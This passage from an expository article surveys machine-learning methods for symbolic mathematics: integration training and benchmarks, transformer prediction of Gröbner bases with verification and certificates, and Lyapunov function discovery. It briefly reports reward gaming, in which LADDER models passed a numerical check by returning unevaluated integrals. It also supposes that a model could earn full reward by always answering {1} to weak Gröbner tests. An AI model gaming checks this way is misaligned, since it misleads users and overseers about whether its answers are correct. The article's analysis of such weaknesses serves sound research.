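and moves to $x^2/(x^4+1)$, then $1/(x^2+1)$ and finally $1/x^2$. But the first denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the original function simplifies to $1/(x^2+1)$, a standard integral. The first "easier" variant is much harder. About 8% of the variants were too hard even for a symbolic engine to solve in five seconds. They did little damage, since a problem that the model never solves earns no reward, but they wasted computation.

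| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Accuracy on 100 test integrals |
|---|---|
| No further training, one attempt | 1% |
| No further training, ten attempts | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the ten original problems | at most 3%, then 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the variants | 82% |

The first row is low because Simonds and Yoshiyama chose integrals that this model couldn't solve. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. The check and training method were the same in both, so the difference comes from the easier problems. Easy problems had a similar effect on multiplication.

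In LADDER, the reward depended on the final answer and on whether the model put it between the right markers. The model could write any working before the answer, and no example showed it how to solve an integral. LADDER therefore doesn't test answering without intermediate steps. Simonds and Yoshiyama didn't train the same model on question-answer pairs, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of training works better.

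Their check was fairly loose. It picked five random points between −10 and 10, took an interval of length 0.1 around each, and compared the area given by the answer with a numerical calculation. It accepted differences of up to 1%, so a coefficient of 201 instead of 200 would pass. It would also usually accept the discontinuous antiderivative of $1/(2+\cos x)$, because there is only about a 10% chance that one of the five intervals contains a jump. Early in the project, models passed the check by returning the integral unevaluated. An unevaluated integral has the right derivative, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

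The 82% score comes from the same check used in training, and an exact check might have given a lower score. The choice of check is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since the untrained model almost never passed it.

### Practising on the test problem

Simonds and Yoshiyama also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee. In this annual contest, students have 20 minutes for 20 integrals, and most solve three to six. Training on 9,000 variants of problems from earlier years raised the model's score from 50% to 73%, averaged over three runs. OpenAI's o1 scored 80%. They graded this exam by comparing the final answers with the official solutions.

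They then trained the model during the test as well. For each integral it had failed, they generated about 800 variants, trained the model on them for 100 steps, and reset it before the next problem. The model solved three or four more integrals this way, which raised its score to 90%. When they applied the same method to the original model, without the earlier training, it solved none of those problems.

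The 90% is the share of problems for which the model produced a correct answer, according to the numerical check, at any point during the 100 steps. It doesn't measure how often the model is right when asked once. Allowing repeated attempts is reasonable if the user can run the check too. But o1 had one attempt and no checker, and Simonds and Yoshiyama advise against comparing the two scores directly.

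In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the easier problems more reliable for differentiation, where the rules of calculus show how to break up a problem. Differentiating $\sin(\cos(x^2))$, for example, requires the derivative of $\cos(x^2)$, which in turn requires the derivative of $x^2$. A program can confirm that each smaller problem is simpler than the larger one, is part of it and has an answer that appears in the larger problem's answer. When a model invented the smaller problems, 21.6% failed at least one of these conditions. Replacing them with problems derived from the rules raised accuracy on the hardest level from 32% to 68%.

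This doesn't mean that a fifth of the variants in LADDER were useless, because a related integral can be good practice without being part of the original. The method is also hard to transfer to integration, because integrals have no rule that always gives the next smaller problem, as the chain rule does for derivatives.

### Finding conserved quantities

The same kind of check works for first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant while a system changes. A weight on a spring, in suitable units, follows the equations $\dot x=y$ and $\dot y=-x$, where $x$ is its position, $y$ its velocity and the dot means the rate of change over time. The quantity $V=x^2+y^2$, which is proportional to the energy, is constant because its rate of change is $2x\dot x+2y\dot y=2xy-2xy=0$. In general, $V$ is a first integral if

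$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\dot x+\frac{\partial V}{\partial y}\dot y=0 .$$

A program can check this by differentiating and simplifying. Finding $V$ is much harder, and for many systems there is no standard procedure.

In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write $V$ directly. They made the data by backward generation. For example, if we choose $V=x^2+y$ and $\dot x=y$, the condition above becomes $2xy+\dot y=0$, so $\dot y=-2xy$. The training problem is then the pair of equations for $\dot x$ and $\dot y$, and the answer is $x^2+y$.

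They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on 400,000 problems of this kind. The model writes no steps, and its answers average 23 tokens. This experiment tests direct-answer training on a pretrained language model, which the AlphaIntegrator paper did not do, although the task is related to integration rather than integration itself. With five candidates per problem, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 12.9% to 43.2% on ordinary problems and from 2.4% to 26.1% on hard ones. A Qwen model almost five times as large, without this fine-tuning, scored 36.6% and 2.6%.

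Zhong and colleagues then continued with GRPO and tried two rewards. The first depended only on the check, giving an answer 100 points if it was a first integral and no positive reward otherwise. The second also gave partial credit to wrong answers that looked like the reference answer. The partial credit was $50e^{-0.1L}$, where $L$ is the smallest number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. An answer one symbol away earns about 45 points, and one ten symbols away about 18. They also compared training on 5,000 ordinary problems with training on 1,000 hard ones.

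| Training after which the model was tested | Ordinary, 5 candidates | Hard, 5 candidates | Ordinary, 70 candidates | Hard, 70 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs only | 43.2% | 26.1% | 72.7% | 62.2% |
| Then check only, ordinary problems | 45.1% | 29.3% | 49.5% | 59.9% |
| Then partial credit, ordinary problems | 49.0% | 31.0% | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| Then check only, hard problems | 37.0% | 26.0% | 71.1% | 63.3% |
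| Then partial credit, hard problems | 41.8% | 33.5% | 74.7% | 63.7% |

Training with the check alone improved the results slightly in some cases and lowered them in others. With 70 candidates on ordinary problems, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 49.5%. Zhong and colleagues think the model had concentrated on a few patterns, so its 70 candidates were nearly the same. Partial credit worked better, but it needs the reference answers, so its success doesn't show that a model can do without question-answer pairs.

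Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning also disappears when the user checks more candidates. The largest gain on hard problems was 7.4 points with five candidates and 1.5 points with 70. This suggests that the model trained on pairs could already produce many of the right answers, and that the extra training moved them higher up its list. Lee, Huh and colleagues reported a compatible result in *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, where the task was to rewrite a polynomial as a combination of simpler ones. Reinforcement learning after supervised training improved accuracy and reduced the computation needed for each answer by up to 75%.

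In at least one case, the extra training corrected the answer itself. The first model found that the answer to a problem involved $\log(x-y)$ but not how it depended on time. After training with partial credit, the model found the correct quantity, $\log(x-y)/t$, which is constant because $\log(x-y)$ grows in proportion to $t$ in that system.

### Many short answers or one long solution

At its best, FISolver solved 63.7% of the hard problems, compared with 23.3% for Mathematica and 42.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model with 684.7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. Neither comparison is quite fair. Mathematica's function is designed to solve systems of differential equations, not to find first integrals, and backward generation favours the trained model, as Davis pointed out for ordinary integrals. FISolver also had 70 attempts at each problem, while DeepSeek had one. With five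 attempts, FISolver's best score was 33.5%, so DeepSeek is probably the better choice for a user who needs the right answer straight away.

Generating 70 short answers took about 1,600 tokens, compared with about 2,900 for a single attempt by DeepSeek. If checking an answer takes little computation, generating many guesses can take less computation than reasoning through the problem once.

The model's performance also depended heavily on the kind of problem in its training data. Its general training data contained first integrals with at most six operators, and it did poorly on a family of equations whose first integrals often have dozens. Zhong and colleagues then trained another version on 340,000 synthetic examples that resembled this family, and it solved 28.4%. Adding 7,000 real examples raised this to 35.4%.

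### Imitation and reward with a different check

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, had more success with a reward that used only the check. They removed one condition from known theorems, kept the versions that had become false, and trained models to give a counterexample. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval always has a largest value. If the interval doesn't have to be closed, the function $f(x)=x$ for $0<x<1$ is a counterexample, because its values get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. A separate small program for each false statement tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

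| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Valid counterexamples | True theorems recognised as true |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 27% |
| After imitating 1,000 counterexamples | 35% | 0% |
| Then reinforcement learning, partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Then reinforcement learning, check only | 50% | 65% |

Imitation helped so little that the difference could be chance, and the model, having seen only false statements, began to invent counterexamples to true theorems. Reinforcement learning improved the counterexamples and, when the reward depended only on the outcome, also corrected this problem. This training used only false statements too, so the correction can't have come from seeing true ones. Part of the gain may be due to the extra training on about 3,500 further problems.

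Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the checking programs. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173. In two of the four errors, a program had accepted an invalid counterexample.

Partial credit helped FISolver, but for counterexamples it made no difference to performance on the main task and left the model worse at recognising true theorems. So it isn't clear in advance whether a check should be the whole reward or only part of it.

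### Trying again after a failed check

A user can get much of the benefit of a check without training the model. Belyy and colleagues at the Technion built a loop in which a general-purpose language model proposes an answer and a computer algebra system checks it both numerically and symbolically. If the answer fails, the model tries a second time. They tested it on about 1,500 hard integrals from textbooks, contests and earlier benchmarks.

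One of their examples is $\int x^7\cos(x^4)\,dx$. Suppose the model answers $\frac14x^4\sin(x^4)$. The derivative is

$$x^7\cos(x^4)+x^3\sin(x^4),$$

so the check not only fails but also shows what is left over. To remove the term $x^3\sin(x^4)$, the model has to add $\frac14\cos(x^4)$, which gives the correct answer. In another example, the model gives $\frac13\log2-\frac59$ for the area under $x^2\log(1+x)$ between 0 and 1. That is about −0.32, although the function is never negative there. The correct value is $\frac23\log2-\frac5{18}$, or about 0.18.

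If feedback doesn't help, the model suggests a way to rewrite the problem. For the first example it might substitute $u=x^4$, which leaves $\frac14\int u\cos u\,du$. The algebra system checks that the new integral equals the old one before the model tries to solve it. This adds a step check, but only for one step, and the model still chooses how to proceed from there. One integral that had defeated both the model and the algebra system contained $x^3$ together with logarithms of $x+2$ and $x+3$. The model solved it after rewriting $x^3$ as

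$$(x+2)^3-6(x+2)^2+12(x+2)-8 .$$

Feedback and rewriting each added verified solutions, even for the leading models, and rewriting helped weaker models more. Belyy and colleagues also estimated what each stage costs for 100 integrals.

| Model | First attempt | First attempt and feedback | Rewriting and solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | \$56.30 | \$60.60 | \$52.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | \$15.90 | \$18.12 | \$34.41 |
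| DeepSeek V4 | \$1.74 | \$5.12 | \$5.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | \$0.50 | \$0.98 | \$0.99 |

Feedback added only 8% to the cost for GPT-5.5 Pro, probably because few of its first answers failed, but almost tripled the cost for DeepSeek V4. Even so, the whole procedure with DeepSeek V4 cost \$10.79, about a fifth of a single attempt with GPT-5.5 Pro. The slides list \$169.80 for the whole procedure with GPT-5.5 Pro, but this seems to count the first attempt twice. Adding up the stages as for the other models gives about \$113.

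A checking loop can also make results worse. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system that divides a problem into parts, solves and checks each part with SymPy, and then combines the results. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of language model on its own solved all 20 every time. The check caught some errors, such as a wrong discriminant in a quadratic equation, but the model often divided the problem badly, and checking the wrong part doesn't help even when the check is correct. The problems were also too easy for a check to add much. Belyy and colleagues avoid most of this risk by asking for a complete answer first and changing the problem only if that fails.

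### Scores on integration benchmarks

Several benchmarks measure how well general language models integrate. *INTEGRALBENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 317 graduate-level definite integrals, many with special functions in the answer. One of them equals $-\frac{\pi}{16}\mathrm{Li}_2(-4)$, where $\mathrm{Li}_2$ is the dilogarithm. The value of a definite integral is a number, so the answer can't be checked by differentiating it. Tang and colleagues asked each model for a formula and a decimal number, and the decimal had to match the correct value to within a millionth.

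The best of the nine models, Qwen3-235B-A22B, found the right number for 50.2% of the problems in at least one of three attempts, and for 28.7% in all three. Its formulas scored higher, at 56.2% and 38.2%, perhaps because language models have difficulty working out many decimal places by hand. The formula scores are less certain. Another language model wrote code to evaluate each formula. As Tang and colleagues describe the procedure, the result had to match the number the tested model had given, so a wrong formula would pass if it matched a wrong number.

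ASyMOB covers more kinds of problem and tests whether a model can handle small changes to a problem. Shalyt and colleagues started with 100 problems, of which 30 are integrals and the rest are mostly limits, series and differential equations. They turned these into 35,368 problems by inserting symbols, large numbers or complicated expressions that equal 1. For example, $\int x^2e^x\,dx$ might become $\int x^2e^{Fx}\,dx$. The method is the same, but the answer now contains powers of $F$.

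| System | Original problems | Symbols added | Numbers added | Expressions equal to 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o with code | 76% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 15.1% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| o4-mini with code | 92% | 69.0% | 74.9% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 84.7% |
| SymPy | 100% | 56.7% | 65.2% | 21.9% |

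SymPy's perfect score on the original problems means little, because Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra to validate them. On the changed problems, the stronger language models did better than SymPy. Welleck and colleagues had found that changing a coefficient could make a small direct-answer model fail. These larger models write out their reasoning, but they still lost a good deal of accuracy when the problems changed. Including the original problem and its answer in the prompt improved three models' accuracy on the harder variants by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

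Running code greatly improved GPT-4o's results but made o4-mini's slightly worse. The problems that o4-mini couldn't solve were usually ones that SymPy couldn't solve directly either. Computer algebra systems can also give wrong answers, as Wolfram Alpha did for a limit whose correct value is $Ae^{C/4}$.

A third benchmark, Piotrowski and Yang's *AntiderivBench*, uses problems from the MIT Integration Bee and harder versions of them. They intend it for testing models and for training them with a program that checks their answers.

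The scores on INTEGRALBENCH and ASyMOB come from models of 2025 or earlier and are out of date. Belyy and colleagues' collection of 1,500 integrals includes some from both benchmarks and from the Integration Bee, and the leading models of 2026 did well on the collection without feedback or rewriting.

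## Gröbner bases and answers that are hard to check

A program can usually check an antiderivative without seeing any intermediate steps, by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original problem. There is no comparably quick test for a Gröbner basis, a standard simplified form of a system of polynomial equations. Researchers have trained transformers to write Gröbner bases directly, which makes this task a good case for Ünsal and colleagues' second claim, that results without intermediate steps may be hard to verify.

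### A simpler system with the same solutions

The equations $xy=1$ and $x^2=y$ together give $x^3=1$, so the system has three complex solutions. One is $x=y=1$, and in the other two $x$ is a non-real cube root of 1 and $y$ is its square. Written as polynomials that must equal zero, the system is $F=\{xy-1,\;x^2-y\}$. Its Gröbner basis, $\{x-y^2,\;y^3-1\}$, has the same solutions but is easier to solve, because $y^3-1$ contains only $y$ and each of its roots gives $x$ directly through $x=y^2$. Gaussian elimination simplifies systems of linear equations in the same way.

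The ideal generated by $F$ is the set of all combinations $a(xy-1)+b(x^2-y)$, where $a$ and $b$ are any polynomials. Mathematicians also fix an order for the terms. Here the term with the highest power of $x$ comes first, and the higher power of $y$ breaks ties, so the leading term of $xy-1$ is $xy$.

A set $G$ of polynomials from the ideal is a Gröbner basis if the leading term of every nonzero polynomial in the ideal is a multiple of the leading term of some member of $G$. $F$ is not a Gröbner basis, because $x-y^2$ is a combination of its members and has leading term $x$, which is not a multiple of $xy$ or $x^2$, the leading terms in $F$.

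To test whether a polynomial belongs to an ideal with Gröbner basis $G$, a program divides the polynomial by $G$. It repeatedly subtracts multiples of the members of $G$ to cancel the leading term, until it can cancel no further. The polynomial is in the ideal exactly when the remainder is zero.

### Buchberger's algorithm

Bruno Buchberger described the basic method for finding a Gröbner basis in his 1965 doctoral thesis. The algorithm takes a pair of polynomials, multiplies each so that their leading terms match, subtracts one from the other, and divides the result by the polynomials already in the set. It adds any nonzero remainder to the set, which creates new pairs to process.

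| Pair | Subtraction | After division |
|---|---|---|
| $xy-1$ and $x^2-y$ | $x(xy-1)-y(x^2-y)=y^2-x$ | New polynomial $x-y^2$ (with the sign changed) |
| $xy-1$ and $x-y^2$ | $(xy-1)-y(x-y^2)=y^3-1$ | New polynomial $y^3-1$ |
| $x^2-y$ and $x-y^2$ | $(x^2-y)-x(x-y^2)=xy^2-y$ | 0 |

The three remaining pairs, which all involve $y^3-1$, also give zero. Buchberger proved that a set is a Gröbner basis if every pair gives zero, so this set is one. The two original polynomials are unnecessary because their leading terms are multiples of $x$, and deleting them leaves $\{x-y^2,\;y^3-1\}$.

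Larger systems can require an enormous amount of computation. *Learning Selection Strategies in Buchberger's Algorithm* (Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner, 2020) quotes an upper limit of $(2d)^{2^{n+1}}$ on the degrees in the basis, for inputs of degree at most $d$ in $n$ variables. For quadratic equations in three variables, this limit is more than four billion. Typical inputs are far easier. With a favourable term order, their limit is $(n+1)(d-1)+1$, or 5 in the same case.

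### Predicting the basis in one pass

In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary transformers on a million question-answer pairs for each type of problem. They generated each answer first and built the problem from it, because computing a million bases would take too long. Random systems would also make poor training data, since a random system with more equations than variables usually has no solutions, and its basis is then just $\{1\}$.

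The answers were restricted to bases of ideals in "shape position". Such a basis consists of one polynomial $h$ in the last variable and a formula for each other variable in terms of the last, as in $\{x-y^2,\;y^3-1\}$. Systems with finitely many solutions, none of them repeated, almost always have a basis of this form after a random change of coordinates. The restriction excludes systems with infinitely many solutions.

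The generator turns the basis into a problem by adding multiples of its polynomials to one another. For example, adding $y(x-y^2)$ to $y^3-1$ gives $xy-1$. Adding $x(xy-1)$ to $x-y^2$ then gives $x^2y-y^2$. The training problem is $\{x^2y-y^2,\;xy-1\}$ and its answer is $\{x-y^2,\;y^3-1\}$. Each step is reversible, so both sets generate the same ideal. The generator made a thousand problems in five variables in about 8 seconds, while the fastest conventional algorithm needed 164 seconds to solve them.

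In the table, the first figure is the share of bases that were entirely correct. The figure in brackets is the share with the right terms, regardless of whether the coefficients were correct.

| Variables | Coefficients are fractions | Coefficients modulo 7 | Coefficients modulo 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 93.7% (95.4%) | 72.3% (79.1%) | 46.8% (77.3%) |
| Three | 88.7% (92.0%) | 78.1% (83.2%) | 50.2% (80.9%) |
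| Four | 90.8% (94.0%) | 71.3% (84.6%) | 51.1% (83.7%) |
| Five | 86.5% (90.6%) | 84.3% (88.5%) | 28.6% (77.9%) |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the number of variables increases, but the generator mixed the polynomials less thoroughly in larger systems to keep them short enough for the model.

The typical error is a basis with the right terms and a few wrong coefficients, especially when the coefficients are integers modulo 31. Kera and colleagues were surprised that fractions were easier, since there are many more possible fractions than remainders. Modular arithmetic has also been hard for direct-answer models elsewhere.

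The way they chose the fractions may also have helped. In the answers, numerators and denominators were no larger than 5. Systems that nobody has built backwards tend to have much uglier answers. The paper gives the example of

$$-\tfrac53y^3-y-\tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac72xy^2-\tfrac53x-2 ,$$

whose basis contains the coefficient $\frac{569520}{427411}$. An accuracy of about 90% on neat answers says little about systems like this one. Davis had a similar objection to backward-generated integrals, which have unusually short answers.

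Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon (2025) defend the training data in *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation*. They proved, under an assumption they call a heuristic, that the problems the generator can produce for a given basis are "Zariski dense". This means that any polynomial equation in the coefficients that holds for all of these problems also holds for every problem with that basis. The theorem covers coefficients that are fractions but not those that are remainders, and it requires at least twice as many equations as variables. The experiments had at most two more equations than variables, so only the two-variable case can qualify. Density is also a weak property, since even the whole numbers are Zariski dense among all numbers. It rules out some systematic gaps in the data, but a generator can satisfy it and still produce most kinds of problem very rarely.

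### Thirteen variables

A transformer compares every token with every other, so long inputs quickly require too much computation. In *HATSolver*, Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025) calculate that seven equations of degree 10 in five variables can take 147,147 tokens. Their model reduces the computation by applying attention first within each term, then among the terms of each polynomial, and finally among the polynomials. They also trained it on progressively harder systems. Accuracy on one set of test problems rose from 34% to 61% with this training, though some of the gain may come from the larger amount of training data.

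They tested it on systems in 13 variables with coefficients modulo 7, again in shape position and generated backwards. Density here measures how thoroughly the generator mixed the polynomials. The two conventional programs ran with a two-hour limit per system.

| Density | HATSolver | STD-FGLM | Msolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52.5% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| 60% | 49.5% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.6% |

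HATSolver got about 99.8% of tokens right, but one wrong coefficient makes the whole basis wrong. It returned a wrong basis for about four in ten of the densest systems, whereas the conventional programs, when they failed, ran out of time and returned nothing. Malhou and colleagues could identify the wrong bases because their generator had kept the answers. Someone with a new system has no answer to compare with, and the model's advantage is largest on the systems that conventional programs can't solve in time.

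### A wrong answer that passes two tests

Suppose a model is given $F=\{xy-1,\;x^2-y\}$ and outputs $\{x-1,\;y-1\}$. A user can easily confirm that the output is a Gröbner basis, because the S-polynomial of its two elements is $y(x-1)-x(y-1)=x-y$, which leaves no remainder after division by $x-1$ and $y-1$.

The user can also divide the original polynomials by the answer. Both leave a remainder of zero, because

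$$xy-1=y(x-1)+(y-1),\qquad x^2-y=(x+1)(x-1)-(y-1).$$

But the answer is wrong, because its only solution is $x=y=1$ and $F$ has two others. The divisions show that the inputs are combinations of the outputs, so every solution of the answer also solves $F$, but they don't show that every solution of $F$ solves the answer.

The missing test is whether each output polynomial is a combination of the inputs. Here $x-1$ is not a combination of the polynomials in $F$, because every such combination is zero at all three solutions and $x-1$ is zero at only one.

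The answer $\{1\}$ is an even simpler way to pass the first two tests. It passes them for any system, because it is a Gröbner basis and every polynomial is a multiple of 1. But it is correct only if the system has no solutions.

The obvious way to run the missing test is to divide $x-1$ by a Gröbner basis of $F$, which the user doesn't have. Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues (2025) write in *Computational Algebra with Attention* that verifying a predicted basis therefore takes a full Gröbner computation, which cancels any time saved by the prediction. In their survey, Shafiq and colleagues also call for research on more efficient checks.

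For systems in shape position, the two easy tests always catch the transformers' most typical error, an answer with the right terms and a wrong coefficient. A basis that passes both tests and has the right number of solutions, counting repeated ones, must be correct. That number is the degree of $h$, so an answer with the right terms has the right number of solutions, and it must fail a test if a coefficient is wrong. For instance, dividing $xy-1$ by $\{x-2y^2,\;y^3-1\}$ leaves a remainder of 1.

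The two tests can't rule out an answer that loses solutions, and a user often doesn't know how many there should be. Two quadratic equations can have up to four isolated solutions, while $F$ has three. A model is unlikely to produce a consistent subset of the solutions by accident, but it could learn to do so if the tests served as its reward. It would then get the full reward for answering $\{1\}$ every time, much as the models in LADDER passed their check by returning the integral unevaluated.

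### The multipliers as a certificate

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer quick to confirm. For the correct basis of $F$, it consists of two identities:

$$x-y^2=y(x^2-y)-x(xy-1),$$

$$y^3-1=(1+xy)(xy-1)-y^2(x^2-y).$$

Anyone can check the identities by multiplying out the right-hand sides, without knowing how the multipliers $y$, $-x$, $1+xy$ and $-y^2$ were found. Together with the two easy tests, the identities prove that the answer is correct. A certificate can also confirm that a system has no solutions. For example, the equations $x=0$ and $xy-1=0$ contradict each other because $1=y\cdot x-(xy-1)$.

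Buchberger's algorithm produces the multipliers as it runs. Its first subtraction is the first identity with the signs reversed. Its second subtraction is $y^3-1=(xy-1)-y(x-y^2)$, and using the first identity to replace $x-y^2$ gives the second identity. A program that records its steps can therefore output a certificate, but it has to carry extra polynomials through the whole calculation, and these can grow much longer than the basis.

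A bare answer contains no multipliers, so the user has to search for them. One method is to choose a maximum degree, treat the coefficients of the multipliers as unknowns, and solve the linear equations from matching both sides of the identity. For $F$, degree 2 is enough, so each of the two multipliers has six coefficients, and there are 12 unknowns for each polynomial in the basis.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the multipliers. In five variables, a multiplier of degree 10 has up to 3,003 coefficients, so seven input polynomials give 21,021 unknowns. In 13 variables, a single multiplier of degree 11 can have about 2.5 million coefficients. If the equations have no solution, either the answer is wrong or the chosen degree was too low.

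This supports the claim of Ünsal and colleagues, but the user needs only the multipliers and not the whole derivation. Backward generation could provide them almost for free. For the training problem $\{x^2y-y^2,\;xy-1\}$, undoing the two disguising steps gives

$$x-y^2=(x^2y-y^2)-x(xy-1),$$

$$y^3-1=(1+xy)(xy-1)-y(x^2y-y^2).$$

The generator has the information needed for these identities, but the training pairs leave it out. A model trained to write the multipliers as well would produce answers that anyone could check, though its outputs would be longer and might contain more mistakes. Malhou and colleagues ask whether a model needs training on the algorithm's intermediate steps to work reliably on systems unlike those in its training data.

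### Guidance inside an exact algorithm

Another way to avoid wrong answers is to let the model make only choices that can't affect correctness, as with the models that choose integration rules for a symbolic engine. Buchberger's algorithm has such a choice at every step, because it can process the pairs in any order. In the example, only two of the six pairs produced a new polynomial. A bad order can add many unnecessary polynomials, each of which creates more pairs.

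Peifer and colleagues trained a small network to choose the next pair by reinforcement learning. The network lost one point for each polynomial addition, so it learned to finish with as few as possible. They trained it only on binomials, which are polynomials with two terms, and showed it only the exponents. It used 22 to 37% fewer additions than the best standard rule. In the easiest setting, it averaged 86 additions, compared with 136 for the rule.

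The agent did badly on slightly different problems. When the researchers added an extra term to roughly one polynomial in ten, it needed about 4,170 additions on average, compared with 872 for the best standard rule. It still found a correct basis every time, because the algorithm doesn't stop until every pair gives zero. HATSolver might return a wrong basis for an equally unfamiliar system.

The agent often chose pairs whose subtraction gave a polynomial of low degree, which led to a fixed rule that always chooses such pairs and needs no network. This rule used 12% fewer additions than the standard rule on the original binomials, and 19 to 33% fewer on the problems with extra terms.

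More recently, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) extended the method to general polynomials in *Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm*. They describe each polynomial by 17 statistics instead of listing its exponents. On four of five types of random system, their agents used 41 to 53% fewer operations than a standard rule based on degree. Like the earlier results, these figures don't include the time the network takes.

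Kera and colleagues measured running times in their work on border bases, which generalise Gröbner bases for systems with finitely many solutions. The border basis algorithm repeatedly multiplies its polynomials by each variable and keeps the products that add something new. Most of the products add nothing new, and in one small example only two of twelve multiplications were necessary.

A transformer predicts which multiplications will be useful, having been trained on records of which ones were useful in earlier runs. The algorithm calls the transformer at most five times, near the end of the calculation, where most of the running time is spent, and then returns to the standard procedure. Even if every prediction is wrong, the algorithm still produces a correct border basis.

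The paper advertises a speedup of up to 3.5 times, but that figure refers to unnecessary multiplications. These are the average running times for systems in five variables:

| Version | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Improved border basis algorithm | 7.60 |
| With the transformer | 2.58 |
| With faster elimination | 0.88 |
| With both | 0.60 |

The transformer alone made the algorithm about three times as fast. Faster elimination, an ordinary programming improvement from the same paper, made it almost nine times as fast, and adding the transformer cut the remaining time by only about a third. With three or four variables, adding the transformer to the faster elimination saved no measurable time.

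The guarantee also limits these systems to problems that an exact algorithm can finish. The border basis experiments stopped at five variables, while HATSolver attempted 13.

### Lyapunov functions

Some problems have no steps to imitate, because nobody knows a general method for solving them. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer on one such problem. The question is whether a system that starts near an equilibrium stays near it. Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that it does if some function $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves.

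The weight on a spring from the previous section becomes an example if we add friction. Its equations are then $\dot x=y$ and $\dot y=-x-y$. The function $V=x^2+y^2$ has the rate of change

$$2x\dot x+2y\dot y=2xy+2y(-x-y)=-2y^2 ,$$

which is never positive, so the equilibrium is stable. $V$ is itself a certificate, since it lets anyone confirm the stability without following the motion.

Backward generation starts from a random $V$ and builds a system by combining motion that lowers $V$ with motion that leaves it unchanged. For $V=x^2+y^2$, the motion $(y,-x)$ runs in circles and keeps $V$ constant, while $(0,-y)$ lowers it. Their sum is the spring with friction. Alfarano and colleagues removed patterns that would let a model read off $V$. For example, if every system moved straight downhill on $V$, finding $V$ would be an ordinary integration problem.

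Their main model learned from a million polynomial systems, each paired only with its Lyapunov function. It found a correct function for 99% of similar test systems on its first attempt. When allowed 50 candidates per system, it solved 73% of the systems that the researchers had generated forwards with a conventional solver. Adding 300 examples of a related, easier problem to the training set raised this to 83%.

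They also tried the models on random systems, after removing some that were clearly unstable.

| Random systems | Conventional solver | Best earlier neural method | Direct-answer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | – | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Many of these systems are probably unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so even a perfect method would score well below 100%. The earlier neural methods were designed for a different task, finding functions that work only near the equilibrium. Even so, this is a clear success for direct-answer training on a problem with almost no worked solutions to train on. Adding 1,000 confirmed answers on random systems to the training data raised the scores on new polynomial systems from 11.7% to 13.5% and from 9.6% to 11.9%.

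All these scores depend on a program that checks the candidates. A system with one Lyapunov function has infinitely many, so a correct answer may not match a reference. For polynomial systems, the program subtracts a small positive polynomial from $V$, then tries to write the result and the rate at which $V$ falls as sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so if the program succeeds, the conditions hold everywhere. The subtraction ensures that $V$ can't be zero away from the equilibrium. In the spring example, $x^2+y^2$ and $2y^2$ are already sums of squares.

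The check can miss correct answers because some polynomials, such as $x^4y^2+x^2y^4+1-3x^2y^2$, are never negative but can't be written as sums of squares. The program can also run out of time. When Alfarano and colleagues gave it functions they knew to be correct, it confirmed 89.6% within ten minutes and 95.3% within an hour. They counted unconfirmed answers as wrong, so the scores for polynomial systems may be too low.

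For non-polynomial systems, the main check searches numerically for a point where one of the conditions fails, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. A second program, dReal, gives a guarantee, but only within a chosen distance of the equilibrium, which may not be enough. For example, for $\dot x=-x+x^3/100$ and $V=x^2$, the rate of change of $V$ is $-2x^2+x^4/50$, which is negative whenever $x$ is between −10 and 10, except at zero. A check up to a distance of 5 would accept $V$, but if the system starts at $x=11$, it moves away from zero and never comes back. The sum-of-squares check would reject $V$ here, but it isn't available for non-polynomial systems.

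The 12.7% in the table comes from the numerical search. dReal confirmed answers for 8.3% of the same systems, and Alfarano and colleagues attribute the difference to timeouts. A guarantee near the equilibrium may be enough for engineers who only need a machine to recover from small disturbances. A global Lyapunov function has to work at any distance, so a mathematician would still have to prove that it works farther from the equilibrium.

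## AI-written proofs and machine-checked steps

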